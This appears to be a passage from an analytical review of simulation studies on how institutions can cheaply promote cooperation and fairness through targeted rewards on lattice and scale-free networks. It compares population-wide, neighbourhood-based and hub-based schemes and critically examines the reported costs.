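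The choice of target also depends on what the institution can observe. According to the abstract of the journal version, *Cost-efficient interventions for promoting fairness in the ultimatum game* (2021), an institution that monitors only the population as a whole has to be stricter about whom it rewards than one that observes agents locally. Information about neighbourhoods can therefore partly replace information about the agents themselves.

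### How much local information saved

Han and colleagues give exact totals for one example under the stochastic imitation rule, with a reward of 3 and more noise (K = 0.3) than in most of these studies. Paying all cooperators cost 2.1 million, while paying only those with a defecting neighbour cost 220,000. Rewarding all 10,000 agents would cost 30,000 a round, so these totals are equivalent to 70 and about seven such rounds.

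The deterministic rule requires a reward of at least 5.2, but with noise a reward of 3 is enough, because a defector earns less once a neighbour copies it. A lone defector earns 7.2 while its neighbours earn 6 with the reward, so one of them will probably copy it before long. The two adjacent defectors then have only three cooperating neighbours each and earn 5.4, less than the cooperators around them. Each has about a two in three chance of switching back in the next round.

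The Ultimatum Game study gives the cheapest scheme of each kind at several rates of random switching, but none of the total costs it reports includes the cost of finding out how each agent's neighbours behave.

| Game and condition | Cheapest population-wide scheme | Neighbourhood scheme | Neighbourhood cost relative to population-wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, no random switching | 2,100,000 | 220,000 | 10% |
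| Ultimatum Game, random switching rare | 530 | 1,395 | 263% |
| Ultimatum Game, 1% random switching, 99% of offers fair | 487,514 | 5,957 | 1.2% |
| Ultimatum Game, 20% random switching, 75% of offers fair | 358,089 | 150,777 | 42% |

Costs are comparable within a row but not between the two games, which have different payoffs and rewards.

When random switching is rare, looking at neighbours first makes it more expensive to promote fairness in the Ultimatum Game. The amounts are tiny, though. Paying 0.1 once to a quarter of the 10,000 agents costs 250, so a total of 530 could be about two such rounds of payments. The institution apparently needs to pay only briefly to promote fairness, so choosing recipients carefully can save little.

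When about 1 per cent of agents, or 100, switch strategy at random in every round, the institution can never stop paying. If it knows only the share of fair agents in the whole population, it cannot tell where the new unfair agents are, so it keeps paying almost everybody, which costs about 975 a round. An institution that looks at neighbourhoods spends about 12 a round.

The Prisoner's Dilemma comparison would probably shift in the same direction if defectors kept reappearing. In Han and colleagues' model, the institution stops paying once everyone cooperates, so the population-wide scheme avoids its largest running cost. Removing one new defector costs 22 if the institution pays only that defector's neighbours, and nearly 55,000 if it pays all cooperators.

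At 20 per cent, the neighbourhood scheme's advantage shrinks again. About 2,000 agents switch strategy in each round, and if they choose evenly among the four, about half of them make low offers. That alone makes about a tenth of all offers unfair, whatever the institution pays. With unfair agents so widespread, many more fair agents qualify for a reward, and the neighbourhood scheme costs about 300 a round, compared with about 716 for the population-wide one.

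## Does rewarding hubs make cooperation cheaper?

In a network with hubs, unlike in a lattice, dozens of agents may copy a single hub, so an institution might achieve as much by paying that hub as by paying all of them. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this in the Prisoner's Dilemma on BA and DMS networks in 2019 and extended the tests to stochastic imitation in 2023. Rewarding only hubs rarely made cooperation cheaper. It changed almost nothing on BA networks, and although it sometimes worked on DMS networks, so did nearly every other rule.

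Both studies set b at 1.8 and started each agent as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability. The networks had 5,000 agents under the deterministic rule and 2,000 under the stochastic one. For every combination of reward and threshold, the researchers ran 30 simulations on each of ten networks and averaged the level of cooperation over the last 25 rounds.

### How much cooperation is there without payment?

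Scale-free networks often reach high levels of cooperation on their own, which leaves little for an institution's incentives to add. Because payoffs add up over all links, a cooperating hub can earn more than a defector with few neighbours. A defecting hub with the same neighbours earns even more at first, but once they copy it, it earns nothing from them. When neighbours copy a cooperating hub, each new cooperator adds 1 to the hub's payoff. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, in *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks*, describe this as a positive feedback that works for cooperating hubs but not for defecting ones.

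Links between hubs strengthen the effect. The oldest and best-connected agents in a BA network tend to be linked to one another, so cooperating hubs can support each other. In *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) found more cooperation on BA networks than on networks with the same degree distribution but random ties. *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks* (2009) reports less cooperation when the hubs have no direct contact.

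The choice of game matters more here than it did on the lattice. On BA networks, Santos and colleagues found that cooperators dominated at every temptation up to 2, and that the main threat to them was the loss a cooperator suffers when it meets a defector. The weak Prisoner's Dilemma sets that loss to zero. Cimpeanu and colleagues knew cooperation would be common in the weak game, but chose it so they could compare their results with those from the lattice. An institution would probably have more to gain in the strict game. *Emergence of Super Cooperation of Prisoner's Dilemma Games on Scale-Free Networks* reports that cooperation fails to emerge on BA-type networks in the strict game, and also in the weak game if agents compare degree-normalised payoffs.

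Even in the weak game, cooperation depends heavily on which hubs start out as cooperators. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) finds that once one hub defects, other hubs are likely to follow. Following the majority can also weaken the hubs' effect. In *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026), a study of contributions to a shared pot, this behavior generally reduced cooperation on scale-free networks.

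### Why payments to hubs miss the remaining defectors

Once most hubs on a BA network cooperate, the remaining defectors are those with no direct link to a cooperating hub. Suppose a defector has three cooperating neighbours, each also linked to a cooperating hub and one other cooperator. Each neighbour earns 2, and the defector earns 5.4. The neighbours keep cooperating because they copy the hub, which earns far more than 5.4. The defector has no link to the hub and earns more than any of its neighbours, so it never switches to cooperation.

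The defector does not change whether the institution pays the hub 5 or 500. If the institution pays the three neighbours 5 each, they each earn 7, the defector copies one of them, and the institution has spent 15. In 2019 Cimpeanu and colleagues argued that their results on BA networks arise because the contests around the hubs are already over, while defectors survive in a stable state around agents with few links.

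How many agents the influence-based rule (NI) reaches depends on the threshold, which in the 2019 study is a share of the largest degree in the network. The numbers follow from the distribution of links. Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Samukhin, in *Generic scale of the "scale-free" growing networks*, derive it for large DMS networks, and *Analytical Solution of the Voter Model on Disordered Networks* (2008) gives a formula for BA networks that is identical when agents have four links on average:

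$$\text{share with exactly } k \text{ links}=\frac{12}{k(k+1)(k+2)} \qquad \text{share with at least } k \text{ links}=\frac{6}{k(k+1)}$$

Half of all agents therefore have two links, the minimum. In a network of 5,000 agents the best-connected one should have about 173 links, the number that one agent on average reaches. NI thresholds then translate roughly as follows:

| NI threshold | Links an agent needs | Agents who can qualify, out of 5,000 |
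|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 5,000 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 1,500 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 330 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 104 | 3 |
| 1 | 173 | 1 |

The neighbours in the example have three links each. To reach them, the institution has to set the threshold below about 0.017. Half of the population can then qualify, which defeats the purpose of targeting by influence.

The simulations support this. On BA networks under the deterministic rule, cooperation hardly responded to NI payments at most thresholds. It rose only at very low thresholds, where the institution paid almost every cooperator and the total cost quickly grew large. At a threshold of about 0.1, small and medium-sized payments sometimes reduced cooperation. Cimpeanu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that NI payments never lead to the exploitation of cooperators, which is hard to reconcile with that earlier result. The safest reading is that the harm was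 small and rare compared with the harm from the other rules.

### Where payments to hubs did work

On DMS networks, the 2019 study found that the institution could reach full cooperation cheaply with a threshold of about 0.6 and small payments. By the table above, only about three agents in 5,000 have enough links to meet that threshold, and they are likely to be among the oldest. In the version of the model that Dorogovtsev and colleagues describe, the network grows from a triangle of three agents, each of which ends up with about 125 links on average in a network of this size.

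These few agents matter because, without payments, the outcome on a DMS network depends heavily on chance. If the oldest agents start as defectors, defection is likely to take over quickly. A small payment adds almost nothing to the income of a hub with a hundred cooperating neighbours. But a cooperating hub with only two cooperating neighbours left earns 2, and a payment of 5 raises its income to 7, above the 5.4 earned by a defector who exploits three cooperators. The hub's neighbours then start to copy it. This is probably how small payments to hubs can succeed, although neither study tracks individual hubs.

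This result deserves caution because, in the same passage, Cimpeanu and colleagues write that thresholds above a minimal one, which include 0.6, did not increase cooperation unless the payments were extremely large. They also report that larger payments at higher thresholds could promote defection. The payments kept cooperators alive next to defecting hubs, and those hubs then grew strong enough to convert the remaining cooperating hubs. The 2023 study does not repeat the finding about 0.6. It describes NI as comparatively costly and says that only very large payments can sway hubs. Both studies conclude that ignoring poorly connected agents makes payments unprofitable or even futile on either kind of network.

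As in the star network, NI can also fail because no hub cooperates. If three hubs qualify and each is equally likely to start as a cooperator or a defector, all three start as defectors in one run out of eight on average, and the institution has nobody to pay in the first round.

On DMS networks, an institution does not need to find the hubs. Under the deterministic rule, Cimpeanu and colleagues found that the population-based rule (POP) led to full cooperation even with minimal payments, however far cooperation had declined when the institution stepped in. Paying when more than half the population already cooperated raised the total cost with little or no benefit. In the 2023 study, paying too eagerly raised the cost by several orders of magnitude.

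This is the reverse of the result for well-mixed populations, where stopping early was by far the most expensive policy. The results differ because a cooperating hub can sustain cooperation without further payments. Suppose a defecting hub has turned 49 of its 50 neighbours into defectors, and those 49 have no other cooperating links. The last cooperating neighbour has one cooperating link elsewhere and earns 1, while the hub earns 1.8 by exploiting it. A payment of 1 raises the neighbour's earnings to 2, so the hub copies it. In the next round the hub earns 1 from that neighbour and 1 from the institution. The 49 defectors earn only 1.8 each from the hub, so they all copy it. From then on the hub earns 50 and needs no payment.

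### How rewards can reduce cooperation

Paying cooperators can leave a Barabási–Albert (BA) network with less cooperation than paying nobody. In well-mixed populations and lattices, by contrast, Cimpeanu and colleagues say a larger reward secures at least as much cooperation as a smaller one.

A defecting hub surrounded by cooperators earns so much that its neighbours copy it. If it has 50 cooperating neighbours, it earns 50 × 1.8 = 90. A neighbour whose three other links are all to cooperators earns 3, or 8 with a payment of 5, and still copies the hub. The institution would have to pay each such neighbour more than 87 to keep it cooperating, whereas a reward of about 5 was enough on the lattice. This is why successful payments on BA networks were often orders of magnitude larger than on lattices.

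A payment of 5 does change what happens next. Suppose that the agents one step further out also have four links each and cooperate, and that the institution pays every cooperator. Under the deterministic rule the neighbourhood then alternates between two states:

| | Defecting hub earns | The 50 neighbours | Cooperators one step further out earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd rounds | 90 | cooperate and earn 8 | 9 |
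| Even rounds | 0 | defect and earn 5.4 | 8 |

After an odd round, all 50 neighbours copy the hub. After an even round, they copy the cooperators behind them, who earn 8 with the reward, and the hub exploits them again in the next round. The hub never changes strategy, because in even rounds it has only defectors to copy.

Without the reward, the cooperators further out would earn 3 in the even round, less than the neighbours' 5.4. The neighbours would go on defecting and the hub would earn nothing from them. Defection would spread outwards at first, but the hub, with no income, would copy another hub it was linked to if that hub switched to cooperation and had 40 cooperating neighbours. With the reward, it earns 90 in every other round and can convert the other hub to defection instead. The payments thus protect the defecting hub by renewing its supply of cooperators. Cimpeanu and colleagues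 attribute the harm to rewards that are too small to convert a cluster to cooperation but large enough to stop defection from running its course there.

The cycle is also expensive. Under the neighbourhood-based rule (NEB) with a threshold of 75 per cent, the cycle in the table continues, and the institution pays the 50 neighbours in odd rounds and the 150 agents behind them in even rounds. This one hub costs the institution 37,250 over the 75 rounds of a simulation. Under POP, the institution pays cooperators across the whole network, and paying 5 to each of 3,000 cooperators costs 15,000 a round, or 1.1 million over 75 rounds.

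The length of the simulations affects how much harm they show. Many of the cycles in the 2019 study ended in full cooperation when run for about 250 rounds, but the researchers stopped at 75 and counted these runs as failures. An institution with unlimited funds might accept the delay, but at 15,000 a round it would have spent 3.75 million by round 250.

The three rules differed in how often they did harm on BA networks under the deterministic rule:

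- POP reduced cooperation at certain medium-sized rewards, across a wide range of thresholds. It did some good with very small or extremely large rewards, provided that the threshold was above about 90 per cent, so that the institution was still paying after the network had settled. Small rewards were cheaper but added much less cooperation.
- NEB did harm over a wider range of rewards and thresholds than any other rule. It was also the only one that reached full cooperation without great difficulty. For that, the threshold had to be just below 1, so that nearly every cooperator with a defecting neighbour qualified, and the reward had to be large enough to convert defectors inside clusters of cooperators.
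- NI did little harm and little good.

The successful version of NEB is close to the rule that worked on the lattice. In 2023, Cimpeanu and colleagues reported the opposite, that low and intermediate thresholds were the cheapest way to promote cooperation. Their result fits DMS networks, where almost any threshold works, better than BA networks.

Rewards can also have no effect on cooperation. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) uses a different model, in which agents can themselves reward or punish others. In that model, when an institution subsidised only ordinary cooperators, there was no more cooperation than without an institution.

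### What changes when agents copy at random

In 2019, Cimpeanu and colleagues expected stochastic imitation to raise cooperation and make harmful cycles rarer or remove them. In their simulations, it instead increased the risk of exploitation, because rewards that were too small now led to the exploitation of cooperators on DMS networks as well as BA networks.

The hub with 50 neighbours helps to explain why. Under the stochastic rule, each neighbour compares itself with only one of its four neighbours per round, so about a quarter of the cooperating neighbours pick the hub and copy it. If the institution pays nothing and no defector switches back, the hub's income falls by a quarter each round, from 90 to about 5 after ten rounds. If the institution pays every cooperator 5, a defecting neighbour who picks one of the cooperators behind it will almost certainly copy that cooperator. Three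 quarters of the defecting neighbours therefore switch back each round, while a quarter of the cooperating ones defect. These two groups are equal in size when three quarters of the neighbours cooperate, and the hub then earns about 67 a round for as long as the payments continue.

Switching from the deterministic to the stochastic rule also changed the level of cooperation without any payment, which rose substantially on DMS networks and fell on BA networks. As a result, the network with the most room for improvement changed from DMS to BA. An institution that knows the pattern of links but not how agents copy one another therefore cannot tell which of the two networks would benefit more from its money.

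With stochastic imitation, POP generally failed to raise cooperation above its level without payments unless the institution paid nearly every cooperator. NI also worked only when its threshold was so low that the institution paid agents with few links too. Relying on NEB alone was the most likely way to reduce cooperation, but NEB was also the cheapest way to get the largest gains, on both networks.

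The set-up probably makes NEB look better in this comparison than it should. Cimpeanu and colleagues stopped all payments under the deterministic rule once every agent had the same strategy, but they let simulations under the stochastic rule run on because agents can make mistakes when they copy. However, an agent whose neighbours all cooperate can only copy a cooperator, and the model includes no random switching, so full cooperation is permanent under both rules. In the stochastic runs, if the institution pays all cooperators under POP or NI, it keeps paying 2,000 agents for the rest of the 500 rounds. Under NEB with any threshold below 1, its payments end as soon as everyone cooperates.

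### What clustering does to the cost

Clustering made cooperation much cheaper to promote. In the 2023 study, under stochastic imitation, the cheapest combination of reward and threshold for reaching any given level of cooperation cost at most a tenth as much on the more clustered DMS networks as on BA networks.

Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008), in *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, studied how clustering affects cooperation without outside incentives. They generated networks of 5,000 agents with the same degree distribution but different amounts of clustering. Each agent compared its earnings with those of one random neighbour and, if the neighbour had earned more, copied it with a probability proportional to the difference. In the most clustered networks, nearly everyone cooperated at temptations to defect up to b = 2. Without clustering, cooperation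 declined steadily as b rose.

The explanation is that clustering slows the spread of a change in a hub's strategy to the agents with few links around it. In a network without clustering, many of these agents have links only to hubs, so when the hub defects, they lose their income and soon defect too. In a clustered network they often have links to one another as well. Two cooperating neighbours of a defecting hub still earn 1 from each other, and when one of them picks the other for comparison, it finds a cooperator. The hub may therefore change back before they follow it.

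This also explains the effect of the imitation rule. Under the deterministic rule, all neighbours check the hub every round and copy it at once if it earns most, so a link between two of them does not protect them. Under the stochastic rule the link does help, and the level of cooperation on DMS networks without incentives is higher.

Clustering stops protecting cooperation when the temptation to defect, b, is high enough. Assenza and colleagues found that as b rose from 2 to 2.5, cooperation on the most clustered networks collapsed to zero, more abruptly than on networks with little clustering. In networks without clustering, agents with fewer links defect first as b rises and hubs defect last, whereas in clustered networks agents switch to defection together, however many links they have. The two studies of incentives used b = 1.8, which is below the collapse, so the low costs they found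 for clustered networks may not hold at higher temptations.

The tenfold difference also seems to reflect more than the effect of clustering on payments. Both networks have the same cooperation target, but DMS networks start closer to it under stochastic imitation, so the institution needs to add less cooperation there. The comparison also excludes schemes in which the institution pays nothing. Where cooperation already meets the target without payment, the reported cost is therefore positive even though the true minimum is zero.

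Other researchers doubt that clustering itself is responsible. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* reports that when each agent's number of links is held fixed across networks, cooperation may not depend on clustering. What matters there is which hubs cooperate, and that depends on how the network is built. BA and DMS networks differ in more than the number of triangles, so comparing them cannot show whether clustering is responsible. *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (2017) gives a reason to look beyond hubs on clustered networks, because groups of agents who are close to one another in a hidden space that shapes the links can, under certain conditions, sustain cooperation better than the most connected agents.

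### Combining hubs and neighbourhoods

An institution might combine NEB and NI if NEB is powerful but risky and NI is safe but weak. Both studies tested a combination under deterministic imitation, using a rule that pays a cooperator only if few enough of its neighbours cooperate and its influence is at least 0.05.

On BA networks, the mixed rule almost eliminated the harmful cycles. On DMS networks, it gave similar results to NEB alone at slightly lower cost, and cooperation responded more predictably to changes in the reward and the neighbourhood threshold. The 2023 study reports that the mixed rule cost less than either NEB or NI alone. Cimpeanu and colleagues recommend it to institutions that don't know how clustered their network is, because it achieves most of the gains on a DMS network and avoids the danger on a BA network.

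What the threshold of 0.05 means is less clear. The 2023 study says that it excludes the least connected agents, the bottom 5 per cent by degree. No cutoff based on degree can do that in these networks, because half of all agents share the minimum of two links, and any cutoff that excludes one of them excludes them all. There are two other ways to read the number:

| Meaning of 0.05 | Links an agent needs | Share of agents excluded |
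|---|---|---|
| 5% of the largest degree (2019 definition) | about 9 | about 93% |
| 5% of the number of other agents (2023 formula) | 250 | nearly or exactly 100% |

Under the 2023 formula the institution would usually have nobody to pay, since the largest hub has about 173 links. The 2019 definition is the only one that fits the results. It excludes about 89 per cent of agents if the largest hub has 125 links, and about 97 per cent if it has 250.

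The mixed rule is therefore a form of hub targeting. The institution pays cooperators among the 330 or so best-connected agents, and only if they have enough defectors around them. This is consistent with the results on BA networks, where paying well-connected agents mostly does little, so the rule may have avoided harm largely by having less effect. When rewards were very large and the neighbourhood threshold was high, the institution got more cooperation on BA networks by dropping the influence condition.

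On the corrected reading, an institution on DMS networks can ignore about 93 per cent of the population and still come close to what NEB achieves, at a slightly lower cost. This conflicts with both studies' general conclusion that ignoring poorly connected agents is futile, and suggests that hubs on clustered networks are worth paying when defectors surround them. The saving was small, though, and came on top of NEB, which requires the institution to observe every neighbourhood. It also came on the kind of network where cooperation was already cheap.

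## Does rewarding hubs make fairness cheaper?

Rewarding hubs did little for cooperation on BA networks, because most hubs there cooperated without payment. Without payment, fair offers are much rarer than cooperation, so an institution has more to gain by rewarding them. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested hub rewards for fairness on networks with hubs (*Chaos, Solitons and Fractals*, 2023). Paying a handful of hubs was the cheapest way to make 75 per cent of offers fair. For 90 per cent or more, it was cheaper to choose whom to pay by looking at their neighbours.

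Cimpeanu and colleagues ran the Ultimatum Game on BA and DMS networks of 2,000 agents, with a high offer of 0.6 and a low offer of 0.1. Each agent started with one of the four strategies at random and copied others under the stochastic rule. The institution could reward fair proposers (HH and HL), fair responders (HH and LH) or only HH agents, and could pick recipients by POP, NEB or NI. The researchers averaged 20 runs for each combination of settings and looked for the cheapest combination that reached each standard of fairness.

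### Why fairness starts from a low level

An unfair hub still earns money after its neighbours have copied it, unlike a defecting hub in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An LL hub with 50 LL neighbours earns 0.5 from each, or 25, the same as an HH hub with 50 HH neighbours. The network therefore does not by itself favour fair hubs.

Unfair hubs also earn more than fair ones at the start. When the high offer is 0.6, an HH agent earns 0.20 from playing an LL agent, who earns 0.30. When the high offer is 0.5, both earn 0.25. If all four strategies are equally common, an LL hub with 50 links earns about 20 and an HH hub of the same size about 17.5. Their neighbours mostly have two or three links, earn about 1, and copy whichever hub they compare themselves with.

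A reward can reverse this. If the institution pays the HH hub 17.78, one of the amounts that worked in the simulations, the hub earns about 35. An LL hub would need 88 links to match that, and only one or two agents in a network of this size have that many.

### Two ways to rank hubs

Degree counts an agent's links but ignores who is at the other end. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore also ranked agents by eigenvector centrality, which makes each agent's score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores:

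$$x_i=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{j\ \text{linked to}\ i}x_j$$

The scores are easy to find, even though the definition looks circular. Every agent starts with a score of 1. At each step, an agent's new score is the sum of its neighbours' scores, and all the scores are then scaled down by a common factor. The steps repeat until the scores settle, at which point λ is the factor by which they grow at each step before scaling.

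Suppose four agents are all linked to one another, and a fifth is linked to one of them and to four agents who have no other links. The fifth agent has five links, more than anyone else, but its eigenvector centrality is only 0.53 on a scale where the top agent scores 1. The three members of the group of four who aren't linked to it have only three links each but score 0.87, because their neighbours are well connected.

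### What each scheme cost

The table gives the total cost of the cheapest scheme of each kind.

| Network | Fair offers required | POP | NEB | Hubs by degree | Hubs by eigenvector centrality | Cheapest hub scheme relative to NEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA | 75% | 168,655 | 112,870 | 66,891 | 66,252 | 59% |
| BA | 90% | 176,377 | 112,870 | 143,260 | 190,862 | 127% |
| BA | 99% | 293,956 | 112,870 | 512,727 | 705,906 | 454% |
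| DMS | 75% | 294,102 | 123,497 | 25,173 | 14,995 | 12% |
| DMS | 90% | 294,102 | 123,497 | 158,095 | 160,555 | 128% |
| DMS | 99% | 342,927 | 123,497 | 1,260,950 | 4,026,960 | 1,021% |

These are the hub schemes behind the last two cost columns, with the number of agents who could qualify and the reward for each:

| Network | Fair offers required | Ranked by degree | Ranked by eigenvector centrality |
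|---|---|---|---|
| BA | 75% | 10 agents, 17.78 | 6 agents, 31.62 |
| BA | 90% | 14 agents, 23.71 | 6 agents, 74.98 |
| BA | 99% | 34 agents, 31.62 | 34 agents, 42.16 |
| DMS | 75% | 8 agents, 10.00 | 2 agents, 17.78 |
| DMS | 90% | 8 agents, 42.16 | 8 agents, 42.16 |
| DMS | 99% | 62 agents, 42.16 | 354 agents, 23.71 |

At 75 per cent on a BA network, the two rankings cost the same within the margin of error, and each costs about 40 per cent as much as POP. On a DMS network the eigenvector ranking does better. Paying two agents costs an eighth as much as NEB and a twentieth as much as POP.

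Cimpeanu and colleagues call payments based on neighbourhoods (NEB) comparatively expensive for most standards of fairness, and write that on clustered networks targeting hubs reduces spending for all but the strictest standard. Their tables do not support this, since NEB becomes cheaper than any hub scheme at 90 per cent on both networks. The gap there is only 27 or 28 per cent, though, and the rewards in the tables fit a grid on which each value is a third larger than the one before, so a finer search could change that result. The gaps at 75 and 99 per cent are much wider.

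The claim that clustering lowers the cost also holds only for the lowest standard. At the 75 per cent standard, the cheapest scheme costs 23 per cent as much on the DMS network as on the BA network, but at 90 and 99 per cent it costs 9 per cent more on the DMS network. Cimpeanu and colleagues find this increase paradoxical, because DMS networks already have more fairness. They suggest that these networks also protect a small minority of unfair agents.

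*Social Diversity Reduces the Complexity and Cost of Fostering Fairness* reports a much higher cost per agent on the BA network than the lattice study found. On the lattice, with random switching rare, the cheapest way to make 99 per cent of offers fair cost 999 for 10,000 agents, or 0.10 per agent. On the BA network it cost 56 per agent. The lattice study used a high offer of 0.5, which is easier to establish, but that can hardly explain a gap of several hundred times. Most of the gap probably comes from the size of the rewards, which must compete with a hub's income on a network with hubs.

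### Why paying hubs stops being enough

Cimpeanu and colleagues attribute the reversal to hubs having too little influence on the poorly connected agents at the edge of the network. The distribution of links supports this explanation. In a network of 2,000 agents, the ten best-connected have a total of roughly 600 links, so at most about 30 per cent of the population is directly linked to one of them. For the 34 hubs that the institution pays to reach 99 per cent, the limit is about 60 per cent.

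Further out, fairness has to spread between agents with similar incomes, and unfair agents there can earn slightly more. Suppose an HH agent has three links, to a fair hub, another HH agent and an LL agent. It earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2. The LL agent also has three links, and its other two neighbours are LL, so it earns 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.3. If the HH agent compares itself with the LL agent, it switches to LL with a probability of 0.73. If the LL agent makes the comparison, it switches to HH with a probability of 0.27. Raising the hub's reward from 17 to 75 changes none of these numbers.

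Two of the HH agent's three neighbours demand a high offer, a share below the 0.7 threshold that worked best on BA networks. Under NEB, the institution therefore pays the agent 56.23, which raises the agent's income to 57.4.

An institution that pays only hubs must go further down the ranking to reach such agents. How far depends on how it ranks agents. When it ranked them by eigenvector centrality on a DMS network, it had to make 354 agents (18 per cent of the population) eligible to reach 99 per cent, compared with 62 when it ranked them by degree. This is probably because an agent next to a high scorer also gets a high score, so a longer list adds agents who surround the hubs already on it and leaves out hubs elsewhere in the network.

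### How a single burst of payments makes a population fair

On each network, a single NEB setting was the cheapest way to meet all three standards. It exceeded 99 per cent fairness, while no cheaper setting reached 75 per cent. Cimpeanu and colleagues call this a tendency towards polarisation. With a large enough reward, the population becomes almost completely fair, after which unfair agents find it hard to return and the institution can stop paying.

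The size of the reward helps explain the tipping. The best-connected agent in a network of 2,000 should have about 109 links, and it earns 54.5 if it and its neighbours are all LL agents. On the BA network, the cheapest reward under NEB was 56.23, just enough for a fair agent with two links to earn more than the biggest unfair hub. Any unfair agent that compares itself with a rewarded one is then almost certain to copy it.

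The payments also lasted only a short time. The total cost of 112,870, divided by the reward, gives about 2,000 payments, an average of one per agent. Nearly 800 agents qualified in the first round, so the whole programme cost as much as about two and a half such rounds.

These payments went to everyone who demanded a high offer, including LH agents, who make low offers themselves. Agents who demand a high share always reject low offers. An HH agent therefore does better than an LH agent against either type, earning 0.5 rather than 0.3 from an HH agent and 0.2 rather than nothing from an LH agent. As a result, HH spreads until LH disappears, even if the institution pays both.

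Under POP, the timing of payments matters more. The cheapest POP scheme for 75 per cent on a BA network paid HH agents only while they made up at most 20 per cent of the population. Since a quarter of the agents start as HH, the institution has to wait until some of them have become unfair, and then pay enough to reverse the decline. Cimpeanu and colleagues compare this to pushing a ball over a hill that gets higher the longer one waits. Paying early and widely can also waste money, because a medium-sized reward converts the population slowly, and with a high threshold the institution meanwhile pays many agents in parts of the network where the payments have no effect.

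These results depend on unfair strategies not returning once they have disappeared. In the model for networks with hubs, agents copy one another but never switch strategies at random, so a population in which everyone makes high offers stays that way. On the lattice, POP became hundreds of times more expensive when 1 per cent of agents switched at random each round. If unfair agents kept appearing, a burst that worked once would probably need repeating, especially if one of those agents was a hub.

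### What the totals add up

Under NI, unlike under NEB, the institution keeps paying an eligible hub in every round in which the hub is fair, no matter how fair everyone else has become. The length of the simulation therefore affects the cost of hub schemes much more than the cost of NEB.

Cimpeanu and colleagues state that they ran every simulation for 500,000 rounds and averaged fairness over the last 25,000, but their costs do not fit this. Dividing each hub scheme's total cost by its reward and by its number of eligible hubs gives the average number of payments per hub, which is between 315 and 493 for all 12 schemes. Paying ten fair hubs 17.78 each per round for 500,000 rounds would cost 89 million, not 66,891. The totals look like sums over 500 rounds. The lattice study ran for 500 rounds and averaged the last 25, so the numbers of rounds given in the later study may be a thousand times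 too large, or the researchers may have added up costs only for the first 500 rounds.

If NEB payments have ended by then, the hub schemes will eventually cost more than NEB at every standard. The next table assumes that hub payments continue at their average rate.

| Network | Fair offers required | Cheapest hub scheme, cost per round | Rounds until it has cost as much as NEB |
|---|---|---|---|
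| BA | 75% | 133 | 850 |
| BA | 90% | 287 | 390 |
| BA | 99% | 1,025 | 110 |
| DMS | 75% | 30 | 4,100 |
| DMS | 90% | 316 | 390 |
| DMS | 99% | 2,522 | 50 |

At 90 per cent, hubs would have been cheaper if the simulations had covered 300 rounds. At 75 per cent on the BA network, they would have been more expensive after 1,000 rounds. Only the advantage on the DMS network at 75 per cent is large enough to last several thousand rounds. So both the running cost of NI and the hubs' limited reach contribute to the reversal.

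In the schemes for 75 per cent fairness, the institution paid the average eligible hub in 63 to 84 per cent of the 500 rounds, compared with 95 to 99 per cent in the schemes for 99 per cent fairness. Hubs were therefore unfair for a substantial part of the time under the cheaper schemes. Since these populations tend to polarise, an average of 75 per cent could mean that three runs in four ended almost completely fair and the fourth almost completely unfair. In that case, an institution that gets only one attempt would have a one in four chance of ending up with an almost completely unfair population.

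### Whom to reward among the hubs

Cimpeanu and colleagues advise institutions to be strict about which hubs they reward and lenient about agents with few links. On BA networks, five of the six cheapest hub schemes fit this advice by paying only HH agents. An HL hub is a poor example to spread, since an LL agent earns 0.75 from every HL agent it meets. On DMS networks, however, only one of the six hub schemes pays only HH agents.

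The researchers also write that rewarding fair responders becomes viable once a network is clustered, and that rewarding fair proposers was already sensible without clustering. Their tables show the opposite. On the less clustered BA networks, five of the 12 cheapest schemes reward every responder who demands a high offer, and none rewards every proposer who makes one. On the more clustered DMS networks, half of the 12 cheapest schemes reward every proposer who makes a high offer.

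The broader conclusion about information is better supported. On the lattice, an institution nearly always did best by rewarding HH agents, so it had to know how each agent behaved in both roles. On both networks with hubs, the best NEB scheme required the institution to know only how agents responded, though it still had to observe each agent's neighbours.

### Hubs that never change their minds

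As with cooperation, the institution cannot reward a hub that is already unfair, and a rewarded hub can still become unfair. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Pinning control of social fairness in the Ultimatum game*, avoided both problems by fixing the strategies of a few agents. A pinned agent always offers half and rejects anything less. Every other agent has an offer and a smallest share it will accept, each of which can be anything between 0 and 1. These agents copy a neighbour or keep their own strategy with probabilities proportional to payoffs, and they make tiny errors when they copy. On BA networks of 1,000 and 10,000 agents, pinning only the largest hub brought the whole population to equal splits.

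Pinning agents at random on the same networks required about 3 per cent of the population, and fairness still collapsed from time to time. The number of pinned agents needed was roughly inversely proportional to the 1.4th power of their degree, so one hub could replace about 25 agents that each had a tenth as many links. Those 25 agents have two and a half times as many links in total as the hub, so concentrating links in one agent has a benefit beyond the number of links.

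The pinned hub's influence seems to reach much further than that of the rewarded hubs. The two models differ in several ways, including the size of a fair offer, the copying rule and the range of strategies, so pinning cannot explain the whole gap. Zheng and colleagues also found that fairness declined slowly after they released the hub, and that pinning it for about 2 per cent of each 4,610-step period was enough to keep the population fair. If rewarded hubs had a similarly lasting effect, an institution could save most of the running cost that makes NI expensive, but Cimpeanu and colleagues did not test payments that stop and start on a schedule.

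A hub that is only sometimes fair does not have this effect. In *Probabilistic fair behaviors spark its boost in the Ultimatum Game*, a 2022 study in which agents act fairly with a certain probability, hubs on BA networks were no more likely than other agents to form fair clusters. When that probability was small, fairness fluctuated strongly and the population stayed unfair for long periods.

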